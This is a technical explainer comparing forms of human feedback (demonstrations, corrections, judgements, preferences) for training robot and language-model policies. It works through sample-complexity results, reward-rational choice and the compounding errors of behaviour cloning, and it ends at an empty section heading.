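# How the form of human feedback affects policy learning: demonstrations, outcome judgements, critiques and preferences

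## Policies, rewards and the kinds of feedback people can give

In learning from human feedback, people, rather than a formula fixed in advance, supply the information about what a machine learning system should do. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to recognise or perform than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what formula could suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and note that even seemingly well-defined formulas can produce behaviour nobody wanted. A person can instead perform the task, correct the system partway through, judge its results, explain a failure or choose between two attempts. These forms of feedback carry different information and require different amounts of effort from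 the person.

### A robot arm and a language model

A policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that selects an action in each situation. For example, one policy might control a robot arm that has to place a mug on a shelf. Another might be a language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and which has been asked how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 2:40 and arrives at 5:15.

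The state is the situation at a given moment. For the arm, it consists of the positions of the joints, the mug and the shelf, which the policy can only estimate from cameras and sensors. The arm's actions are small movements of its joints or gripper. For the language model, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the question plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H)$, and the number of actions in it, $H$, is the horizon. An arm that receives ten commands a second for thirty seconds has a horizon of 300.

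A language model's horizon depends on what counts as an action. *CPGD* (2025) describes two conventions, in which an action is either a single token or the entire response. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) uses the first and equates the horizon with the token budget. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the second as the usual setup for training on human preferences, with a horizon of one. So a theorem about how learning gets harder as the horizon grows may not apply to a given language model, depending on which convention its proof assumes. Language models also differ from the arm in that adding a token to a text has one possible result, while the same command to the arm can leave the mug in slightly different places.

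A reward is a number attached to an action in a state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return. With language models the reward is typically zero for every token except the last, which carries the score of the complete answer, and $\gamma$ is 1. One could reward the arm the same way, with 1 if the mug ends up on the shelf and 0 if not. The learner then has to work out which of 300 movements deserved the credit or the blame, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

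Data are on-policy when the policy now in training produced them. A recording of an expert steering the arm is not on-policy, nor is an attempt by last week's version of the network. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, training only on fresh attempts is usually more stable, while algorithms that reuse old attempts need less data. People who work on language models use the term more loosely. Lambert, for example, applies it to more than 100,000 reasoning samples that the company DeepSeek drew from an earlier checkpoint and used to fine-tune its base model.

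### What a person could supply

Suppose both policies make a mistake. In all the arm's training examples, the mug stood next to a blue bowl. Today the mug is at the other end of the table, but the arm still reaches towards the bowl and closes its gripper without grasping anything. The language model subtracts 2.40 from 5.15 as if the times were decimal numbers, gets 2.75, and answers "2 hours 75 minutes". The right answer is 2 hours 35 minutes.

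| Form of feedback | Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A person steers the arm by remote control from the start until the mug stands on the shelf | A person writes a complete answer to the question |
| Correction | A person takes over as the gripper heads for the bowl, and steers it to the mug | A person keeps the model's opening and rewrites the rest: 2:40 to 5:00 is 2 hours 20 minutes, plus 15 minutes |
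| Outcome judgement | "Failed" | "Wrong" |
| Step judgement | Raising the arm: good. Turning towards the bowl: bad | Reading off the two times: right. Subtracting them: wrong |
| Causal diagnosis | "It went for the bowl, and the bowl has nothing to do with the task" | "It treated minutes as hundredths of an hour" |
| Pairwise preference | Of two failed attempts, the person picks the one that left the bowl standing | Of two correct answers, the person picks the one with clearer working |

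In both demonstrations and corrections, the person produces good behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes a demonstration, which does not depend on any attempt by the learner, from a correction, which changes a particular flawed attempt into a better one. The person correcting the arm therefore starts where the arm went wrong, a situation that an expert working from scratch might never reach. Kaufmann and colleagues further distinguish changes to a finished attempt from interventions during one. After an intervention, nobody knows for certain how the original attempt would have ended.

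Judgements of individual steps are easier for the learner to use than judgements of outcomes, but harder for the person to give. Someone who judges a whole attempt has plenty of context, but the learner must still work out which actions led to the result, which is the credit assignment problem. Judging single actions mostly removes that problem, but few people want to grade 300 movements, and they can't always tell what a movement was worth until they see where it led.

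Causal diagnosis is the least settled of these forms. The most similar form in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues is the importance label, where a person marks the parts of a scene that matter. They class it as supplementary because knowing that the bowl is irrelevant does not by itself convey that the mug belongs on the shelf. In one method they describe, people compared two attempts and also marked the image regions they based their choice on. The algorithm then altered the unmarked regions at random, on the assumption that the person's preference would stay the same.

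A program or another model can produce any kind of feedback in the table in place of a person. Such simulated feedback is common in research. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest one reason is that human answers arrive late, vary in reliability and require a usable interface to collect. An experiment with simulated labels can show how useful the information in a form of feedback is to a learner, but not whether people can supply that information accurately.

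### How taxonomies sort feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions along which feedback varies. Four of these dimensions account for most of the differences in the table.

Feedback is absolute if it concerns one thing on its own, such as the label "failed", and relative if it compares one thing with another. A preference is relative, so a person can rank two failures without revealing that both are failures. Feedback also varies in granularity, from a single action to a segment, a whole attempt or the system's behaviour in general ("never fold shirts, hang them up"). It can address an instance, which is a particular piece of behaviour, or a feature, which is a property that many situations share. It can also refer to behaviour the person has observed or has to imagine.

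In this scheme, a demonstration is absolute and hypothetical, and usually covers a whole attempt. A correction is relative, because it refers to what the learner did, and tends to cover only a few steps. Outcome and step judgements are both absolute judgements of observed instances and differ only in granularity. The classification by Metz and colleagues has no separate category for causal diagnosis. The closest categories are feature selection and feature saliency, which are both at the feature level, where one remark may apply to many situations, as when a person rules out the bowl as a cause in every kitchen that has one.

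The other five dimensions are the intent behind the feedback, whether it is deliberate, whether the person volunteers it or answers a query, how many options they have, and whether the learner has other sources of reward. Some of these affect how the feedback should be interpreted. For example, chat users who choose to click "thumbs down" are probably more annoyed than a paid rater who has to click something, and silence from a user who was free to object can count as mild approval.

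How feedback is categorised is partly a matter of choice. Metz and colleagues call corrections relative, while Kaufmann and colleagues class them as feedback on a single attempt, though they grant that one could read a correction as comparing the old attempt with the new one. The choice matters when an algorithm has to learn from the correction.

### Two routes from feedback to policy

The direct route is imitation. The designer collects a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of states paired with good actions and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ so that those actions become more probable in those states:

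$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, and language model researchers call it supervised fine-tuning. It needs no reward and, in its basic form, no attempts by the learner. However, the objective has no term for consequences, so an error of one centimetre in mid-air counts about as much as the same error at the edge of the shelf. *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success, because each action alters the states that follow.

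The indirect route infers a reward from the feedback and then optimises it by reinforcement learning. When the feedback is demonstrations, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it and behaviour cloning as the two main approaches to imitation. When the feedback is preferences, the designer usually trains a reward model, a network that learns to give higher scores to the options people preferred.

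It may seem odd that a shove or a press of the off switch could yield a reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single account of how. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from some set of options, and assume that people tend to choose what scores well under the reward $r$ they have in mind:

$$P(c \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big).$$

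Here $\psi(c)$ is the trajectory that the choice stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is very high the person almost always picks the best option available. An algorithm can then use Bayes' rule to find which rewards would make the observed choice likely. For a preference, the options are the two attempts the person is shown. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have performed. Someone who presses the off switch has chosen to have the arm stop and stay still rather than do whatever it was about to do.

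The framework's weak point is that the set of options the person chose from is known only in explicit comparisons. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about this set can lead to a wrong reward. For example, if a person who pushes the arm chose that push from among all possible pushes, its exact direction and size are informative. But if they only meant "anywhere but there", the algorithm should conclude only that the new path is better than the old one. Researchers still build on the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops.

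Many systems combine the two routes. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model it built shortly before releasing ChatGPT, in three stages. It first fine-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. It then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model rather than a person scoring each new answer.

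Imitation and reward inference can each use more than one form of feedback, and demonstrations can serve both. A designer can train a policy to imitate a correction, or treat the correction as a preference for the corrected attempt over the original. Some algorithms adjust a policy from preferences without a separate reward model. Imitation depends on somebody being able to do the task well, whereas an inferred reward only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimises it too hard can score well while behaving badly. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that inferring a reward from demonstrations is also difficult because several rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

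### Four meanings of "difficult"

Whether one form of feedback makes learning easier than another depends on whether we measure the number of inputs people have to give, the time and skill each input takes, the number of attempts the learner has to make, or the computation training uses.

Reinforcement learning from outcome judgements can require less human skill than behaviour cloning but far more attempts by the robot. To illustrate with invented numbers for the mug, suppose fifty one-minute demonstrations are enough for behaviour cloning. A practised operator spends fifty minutes giving them, and the learner makes no attempts during training. Suppose reinforcement learning from outcome judgements needs 2,000 attempts of thirty seconds each. The arm is then busy for almost 17 hours, and somebody has to put the mug back on the table each time. Judging the attempts takes about 33 minutes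 at one second each, and anyone can do it. If a camera judges them instead, no human judgements are needed, but the arm still has to make 2,000 attempts.

A language model's attempts require little besides computation, since each consists of generating text and many can run in parallel. Each attempt by a robot also takes physical time and can break an object, such as a mug.

Metz and colleagues divide the effort of giving one input into mental load, time and the knowledge a task demands, and expect demonstrations and descriptions to be among the more taxing forms. Watching and judging takes less effort, since people need not be able to do the task themselves. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF-Blender* that people cannot do some robot control tasks. But people do not always prefer the forms that take less effort. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people usually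 preferred ranking the system's proposals when the range of possible actions was large, and preferred to improve an attempt themselves when the task was complex.

There is also a trade-off between the effort each input takes and the number of inputs needed. A pairwise preference is quick to give but carries little information, so the learner needs many of them. A reward model reduces the work for people, who label a small share of the attempts while the model scores the rest, but this approach requires more attempts and computation. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning on language models takes a far larger investment in infrastructure than supervised fine-tuning does.

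Theorists mostly study sample complexity, the number of examples, labels or attempts a learner needs to reach a stated performance. A "sample" can be a human label in one theorem and one of the learner's own attempts in another, and a bound on the number of one doesn't bound the number of the other. To explain why one form of feedback needs fewer labels than another, a theory also has to measure how much a single label narrows down the possible rewards, as *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) does for feedback in words.

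## How much one piece of feedback tells the learner

### A hidden solution with six steps

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* compares four kinds of feedback on the same puzzle, which has a hidden solution of $L$ steps. For each step the learner picks from a finite set $S$ of candidates, only one of which is right. It submits a complete attempt, gets feedback and tries again. With ten candidates for each of six steps, this amounts to guessing a six-digit code.

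| Feedback on an attempt | Order of growth | Value for 10 candidates and 6 steps | Most attempts a careful player needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert \cdot L$ | 60 | 55 |
| Position of the first wrong step, and the right step | $L$ | 6 | 7 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 | 2 |

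The orders of growth describe how the difficulty scales as the solution gets longer or the candidates more numerous. They differ slightly from the last column, which counts attempts for the six-digit code. A player who hears only "wrong" rules out one of a million codes with each failed attempt. A player who learns where the first mistake is can settle the digits from left to right. Each failed attempt then rules out one of the nine wrong values for one digit, so the player fails at most 54 times and succeeds by the 55th attempt. If the feedback also supplies the right digit, every failure settles at least one digit, and the player succeeds by the seventh attempt. A player who sees the solution after a first guess only has to copy it.

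The forms of feedback differ in how many codes a single reply rules out. Suppose the code is 487305 and the player tries 482913. "Wrong" leaves 999,999 possible codes. "The first mistake is the third digit" leaves 9,000, because the first two digits must be right and the third can't be 2. Adding that the third digit should be 7 leaves 1,000, and revealing the whole code leaves one.

Marking every step, rather than only the first wrong one, can help even more. In a second example in the paper, each step is a choice between 0 and 1. The complexity is of order $2^L$ with a verdict on the whole string, but only 1 when every position is marked right or wrong, because each mark reveals the correct choice.

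These figures apply to a learner that starts with no idea of the answer. A language model that gets each of six steps right 90% of the time, independently, gets all six right in about 53% of its attempts, so a plain "right" or "wrong" is far more useful to it than to someone guessing codes. The puzzle also leaves out the work of giving feedback. An answer key may be enough to show that a result is wrong, but somebody has to follow the reasoning to find the first mistake, and solve the problem to write out the solution.

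### Transfer eluder dimension

These are the growth rates of the transfer eluder dimension. It extends an older measure, the eluder dimension, from learners that see a numerical reward after each action to learners that never see the reward and must learn from the feedback alone.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which determines the reward of every action. In the code puzzle, a hypothesis is a candidate code. After each piece of feedback, the learner keeps only the hypotheses that fit. Trying a new action can teach the learner something new about its reward only if the remaining hypotheses disagree about that reward by more than a small amount. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could still teach the learner something new about its reward after feedback on all the earlier ones.

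To make this precise, let $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ be a penalty between 0 and 1 that is zero when hypothesis $\eta$ is consistent with feedback $o$ on action $a$. An action $a$ holds no surprise after $a_1, \dots, a_n$, at precision $\epsilon$, if for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon .$$

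Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback the learner would get on $a_i$ if $\eta'$ were true, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could achieve on that feedback. The left side holds when $\eta$ fits this feedback almost as well as any hypothesis could. The right side requires $\eta$ and $\eta'$ to agree about the reward of $a$. "Transfer" refers to this step from evidence in the feedback to a conclusion about the reward.

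If a player is told only whether each code is right, they can try hundreds of thousands of codes and the next one might still be right, so the dimension is very large. Once the player has seen the solution, only one hypothesis remains, and they can predict the verdict on every code.

The transfer eluder dimension, $d$, also limits how much reward a learner loses while learning. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* proposes HELiX, an algorithm that keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them. Ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set, the reward it loses over $T$ rounds compared with always acting optimally grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$, so cutting $d$ to a quarter halves the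 bound.

The paper also proves that richer feedback is no harder to learn from than the reward itself if the feedback is "discriminative", meaning that feedback on an action helps tell apart any two hypotheses that disagree about that action's reward. The paper does not class pairwise preferences or expert actions as discriminative, so the guarantee does not cover them.

In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the same model prompted to form one hypothesis and act on it, but used about four times as many tokens. Because both versions received the same kind of feedback from the game programs, the experiment is evidence for the algorithm but does not test whether the four rows of the table hold outside the puzzle.

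### What the guarantee assumes

The learner must be able to interpret the feedback, meaning that it can tell whether a given hypothesis conflicts with the feedback. It need not know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. If it is told "match", it can rule out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. If it is told that it missed and that the coin seems to favour tails, it can start to doubt 0.5, but only if it can interpret the remark. When the learner can detect no connection between the feedback and the reward, as with random text, the dimension is infinite and no algorithm is guaranteed to improve.

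The feedback must also be unbiased. It can contain mistakes, but the true hypothesis has to fit it at least as well as any other on average. Someone who occasionally points to the wrong digit slows the player down, but someone who always objects to a 7 in third place, even when 7 is right, leads the player to discard the correct code. If the true hypothesis can miss the best fit by up to $\Delta$ on average, the bound on lost reward gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round, which more feedback of the same kind doesn't remove.

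Finally, the true hypothesis must be in the learner's set. If the code has seven digits, a learner that considers only six-digit codes will never find it, however much feedback it gets. The proof for HELiX assumes the maximum possible loss in every round where the true hypothesis is missing from the set, so it guarantees nothing if that hypothesis is missing throughout. This could easily happen when a language model invents the hypotheses. In ten Battleship games checked by hand, the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps. But Battleship has fixed rules and a small board, and the reasons a robot drops a mug are harder to list in advance.

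### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

The code puzzle has one right answer. People who teach a robot usually have graded preferences and express them imperfectly. Reward-rational choice, the account by Jeon and colleagues that treats every input as a noisy choice from a set of options, is designed for this case. Written out in full, the probability of choosing $c^*$ from the options $\mathcal{C}$ is

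$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)},$$

where $r$, $\psi$ and the reliability $\beta$ mean the same as before. The sum in the denominator runs over every option the person had. The same reward therefore makes a choice more or less likely depending on the alternatives, and the forms of feedback differ mainly in what those alternatives are.

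| Form | Options | Trajectory the choice stands for | What follows if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The one performed | It is at least as good as every alternative |
| Correction | Every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment | The arm's original path, bent smoothly through the new position | It is at least as good as the path from any other displacement |
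| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The one chosen | It is at least as good as the other |

A correction takes the most work to interpret because a push is not a trajectory. The algorithm keeps the start and end of the arm's path fixed, moves the point where the person pushed, and finds the path closest to the original that passes through the moved point. With two options, as in a comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise preferences.

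Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The reward has three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal. Choosing the path around the rug rules out every reward that favours walking on it, but reveals nothing about the goal. Demonstrating that path also rules out rewards that favour dirt or penalise the goal, because the person could have clipped the edge of the rug or stopped short of the goal. A correction reveals almost as much as the demonstration, but nothing about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

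How the learner should interpret a demonstration depends heavily on $\beta$. In the six-digit code example, the right code has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. At $\beta = 1$, a person comparing the right code with a wrong one picks the right one 73% of the time. The same person, choosing freely among a million codes, would demonstrate the right one about three times in a million. For the demonstration to be right even half the time, $\beta$ has to be about 14, but then the person would get only roughly one comparison in a million wrong. No real person has both of these error rates, so an algorithm that learns from several forms of feedback needs a separate $\beta$ for each. The formula by Jeon and colleagues for combining the forms allows this.

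An algorithm can use the same model to choose which form of feedback to request next. It estimates how much each form would narrow down the possible rewards and requests the most informative one. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, this procedure favoured demonstrations at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons later, to refine the estimate.

### What each form can reveal about the reward

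With unlimited feedback, the ranking changes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* asks which rewards remain possible after a person has given every piece of feedback of one form that the environment allows. It takes the reward of a trajectory to be a weighted sum of known features, $r_w(\xi) = w^\top \Phi(\xi)$, such as time spent on the rug and distance from the goal. The learner has to find the weights $w$. If the person never errs, each judgement that $\xi^+$ is at least as good as $\xi^-$ gives one inequality,

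$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0,$$

which cuts away the part of the space of weights that disagrees. The paper measures the remaining ambiguity as the volume of the weights that satisfy all the inequalities, after limiting the length of $w$ to 1.

The paper's three propositions state that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A demonstration implies that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting point, and a person could convey each of those inequalities with a comparison. Comparisons can also convey everything that corrections and stops imply. In addition, they can rank two bad trajectories, which demonstrations of optimal behaviour never do, and trajectories with different starting points, which corrections never do.

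The result depends on several conditions:

- The reward is linear in features that the learner already knows.
- The feedback is unlimited and free of errors.
- The person can compare any two trajectories, wherever they start.
- At least one comparison adds something that the other form does not already imply.

Without the last condition, comparisons could tie with the other form. The third condition matters most, because the set of all comparisons contains, by definition, every inequality the other forms can produce, so those forms could at best match it. That set is also very large, since an environment with only 1,000 trajectories has 499,500 pairs. The propositions therefore describe what a learner could in principle infer from comparisons, and give no reason to expect that a hundred comparisons would be more informative than a hundred demonstrations.

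The paper finds the opposite order when there is little feedback. In 100 runs on one small gridworld, a program generated between 1 and 20 random pieces of each form of feedback. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount, though comparisons came close at 15 to 20 pieces. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity remaining. A demonstration counted as one piece, like any other form, although it covers the best action in every state it passes through and would usually take a person longer to give.

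The choice of comparisons also matters. In a second set of environments, where the robot had to avoid lava, randomly chosen emergency stops led to better rewards than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops came just before the robot entered the lava, the most important feature of the reward, while two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

Even every possible comparison would leave some ambiguity about the rewards. When there are two options, the choice probability depends only on $\beta$ times the difference in reward. Adding the same number to the reward of every trajectory leaves that probability unchanged, as does doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$. Human error can help the learner estimate the size of the difference. If $\beta$ is 1 and a person prefers the first trajectory 73% of the time, the difference in reward must be about 1. A person who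 never errs would choose it every time, whether the difference was 0.1 or 10. The size matters when actions have uncertain results, because the learner may have to weigh a small chance of breaking the mug against a guaranteed saving of time.

Demonstrations and corrections only compare trajectories with the same starting point, so the learner also can't infer from them whether one starting point is better than another. For example, a reward with a bonus for starting on the left side of the table would fit them as well as the same reward without the bonus. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the policy can't influence where it starts.

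### Settling one case and settling the reward

A demonstration is the most informative kind of feedback in the code puzzle, but comparisons are more informative in the machine-teaching propositions. The results differ partly because the puzzle concerns a single piece of feedback and the propositions concern an unlimited supply. Another reason is that the puzzle measures how soon the learner knows what to do, while the propositions measure how precisely it knows the reward.

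Suppose a robot can take four routes to a shelf, and a person demonstrates route A. If the person made no mistake, this one demonstration identifies the best route. Finding it through comparisons would take three, because each comparison can eliminate only one route. But if someone then blocks route A, the demonstration doesn't help the robot choose among the other three, which could be ranked in any of six orders. Five well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank all four routes, which lets the robot choose the best one left whichever route is blocked.

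This difference does not appear in the code puzzle because every wrong answer earns zero, so anyone who knows the single right answer also knows the reward of every other attempt. If wrong solutions could earn any amount of partial credit, the demonstration would still show the learner exactly what to submit, but not how much credit other attempts would earn. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* acknowledges that the transfer eluder dimension becomes unbounded in such a case, even though the task is trivial. HELiX solves it in one step because it stops exploring once the same action is best under all its hypotheses. A large transfer eluder dimension therefore does not prove that learning is hard, although a small one can show that it is easy.

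The remaining ambiguity matters more if the policy will face new situations. Copying is enough if someone has already shown the best action in every situation the policy will face. But a new situation may require a choice between options that no demonstration covered, and the best action may then differ between two reward functions that agreed on all the old cases.

Even unlimited comparisons can leave this problem unsolved if they all come from one environment. In a room without a rug, no two trajectories differ in how much rug they cross, so no feedback can reveal what the person thinks about rugs. More generally, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that if a second environment allows trajectories to differ in ways that the first does not, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but violates feedback from the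 second. Across 200 small gridworld layouts that the researchers sampled, optimal demonstrations left only a narrow range of possible rewards in some layouts and a wide range in others. The robot arm that reached for the blue bowl had a similar problem. Because the bowl always stood beside the mug, few trajectories could distinguish a reward for approaching the mug from a reward for approaching the bowl. Moving the bowl once might have helped more than another fifty demonstrations.

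The paper's remedy is an algorithm that first selects the environments that expose the most new inequalities, then selects feedback within them. In 6×6 gridworlds, the resulting rewards led to optimal behaviour in ten unseen layouts with every form of feedback. Randomly chosen feedback did worse with the same number of queries. However, the algorithm requires the true weights, and a person who could write those down would not need to teach them through feedback. In practice, someone has to guess which situations will distinguish between the plausible rewards.

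## Learning from demonstrations

A learner can also copy the demonstrated actions without inferring the reward behind them. Copying takes little computation and works well while the policy stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. Much of the theory concerns what happens when the policy leaves those situations.

### Copying actions and copying tokens

Written as a loss to minimise over $n$ demonstrations, the behaviour-cloning objective is

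$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\big),$$

where $i$ counts demonstrations and $h$ counts actions. For a language model, $s_h^i$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and $a_h^i$ is the next token, which makes this the loss of supervised fine-tuning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, accordingly treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

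Suppose a person answers the train question with "2 hours 35 minutes", and the model gives these four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.99. The loss is 0.86, of which 0.69 comes from "35". Training on this example therefore mostly raises the probability of "35" after "2 hours".

The arm's actions are lists of numbers. If its policy predicts an average movement and adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements.

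Both policies train on states from the demonstrations but act in states that their own earlier actions produced. During training, the model continues from "2 hours" because a person wrote it. In use, the model may have written "3 hours" instead, and the demonstrations may not show how to continue from there.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this mismatch can make the loss grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete failure, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states the expert visits. The argument then runs as follows:

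1. Until its first mistake, the policy acts as the expert does and visits the same states, so its average error rate there is $\varepsilon$.
2. Over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $H\varepsilon$.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covers. Training puts no limit on its error rate there, so it could fail at every remaining step, at a cost of at most $H$.
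4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $H\varepsilon \times H = \varepsilon H^2$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 100 failed steps, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing. Even a policy that never recovers from a mistake fails at fewer steps on average. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step, it has left by step $t$ with probability $1 - 0.99^t$. Summing over 100 steps gives an average of 37.2 failed steps. A policy that recovered immediately after every mistake would fail at one step on average.

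| Horizon | Failed steps if the policy recovers at once | Failed steps if it never recovers | Bound $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

If the learner doesn't recover from its mistakes, a horizon ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many mistakes. The bound can't be improved in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If it errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, the paper's formula gives 28.7 mistakes on average over 100 items when the learner has to predict from its own outputs.

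The third step is the weak point, because a policy that has learned to recover from a mistake would not keep failing for the rest of the attempt. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert gives the right action for states the learner has reached.

### When longer attempts are no harder to learn

The quadratic bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. But longer demonstrations also contain more actions to learn from, so $\varepsilon$ may fall as $H$ rises.

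Suppose an expert always takes the same action in the same state, and a learner chooses among $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner discards every policy that disagrees with any action in the $n$ demonstrations. A policy that would leave the expert's path in a fraction $p$ of attempts survives with probability $(1-p)^n$. So, with probability $1-\delta$, every surviving policy leaves the path in at most $\log(N/\delta)/n$ of its attempts. This bound doesn't depend on the horizon. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, a surviving policy makes a mistake in at most 1.7% of attempts, whether they are 10 or 1,000 actions long.

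Foster, Block and Misra proved a more general result in 2024 that also covers experts who vary their actions. As Rohatgi and colleagues restate it, the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises the behaviour-cloning loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_{\mathrm{Hel}}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ is the distribution of attempts that $\pi$ produces. $D_{\mathrm{Hel}}$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. If each whole attempt gets a score between 0 and 1, the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at most $D_{\mathrm{Hel}}$. With the numbers above, the shortfall is at most 0.18, however long the attempts are.

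Part of the contrast with Ross and Bagnell comes from scale. In their setting an attempt of 100 steps can lose 100 points, whereas here it can lose only one. Dividing their $\varepsilon H^2$ bound by $H$ to match this scale gives $\varepsilon H$, and the remaining $H$ cancels if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/H$. The cancellation also requires that the set of candidate policies doesn't grow much with the horizon, which is plausible when one network chooses every action.

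The harder condition to meet is that the candidates include the expert's policy. A small language model cannot represent everything people write, and a robot policy that sees only the current image can't fully copy an expert who remembers earlier ones. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when this condition fails, the error can again depend on length. In some cases the best candidate is within a squared distance of $e^2$ from the expert, but next-token prediction selects one at a squared distance of order $e^2 H$, up to the maximum distance. For example, if the best candidate is within a squared distance of 0.0001, the selected one could be at 0.1 for a text of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants. The result can be even worse if some candidates give zero probability to tokens that occur in the demonstrations, because a single such token makes a candidate's loss infinite.

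The same paper proves that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token incurs a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. Another estimator avoids this but requires a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models. For a simplified class of language models, the paper also shows that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with length altogether, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

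### Why robot movements are different

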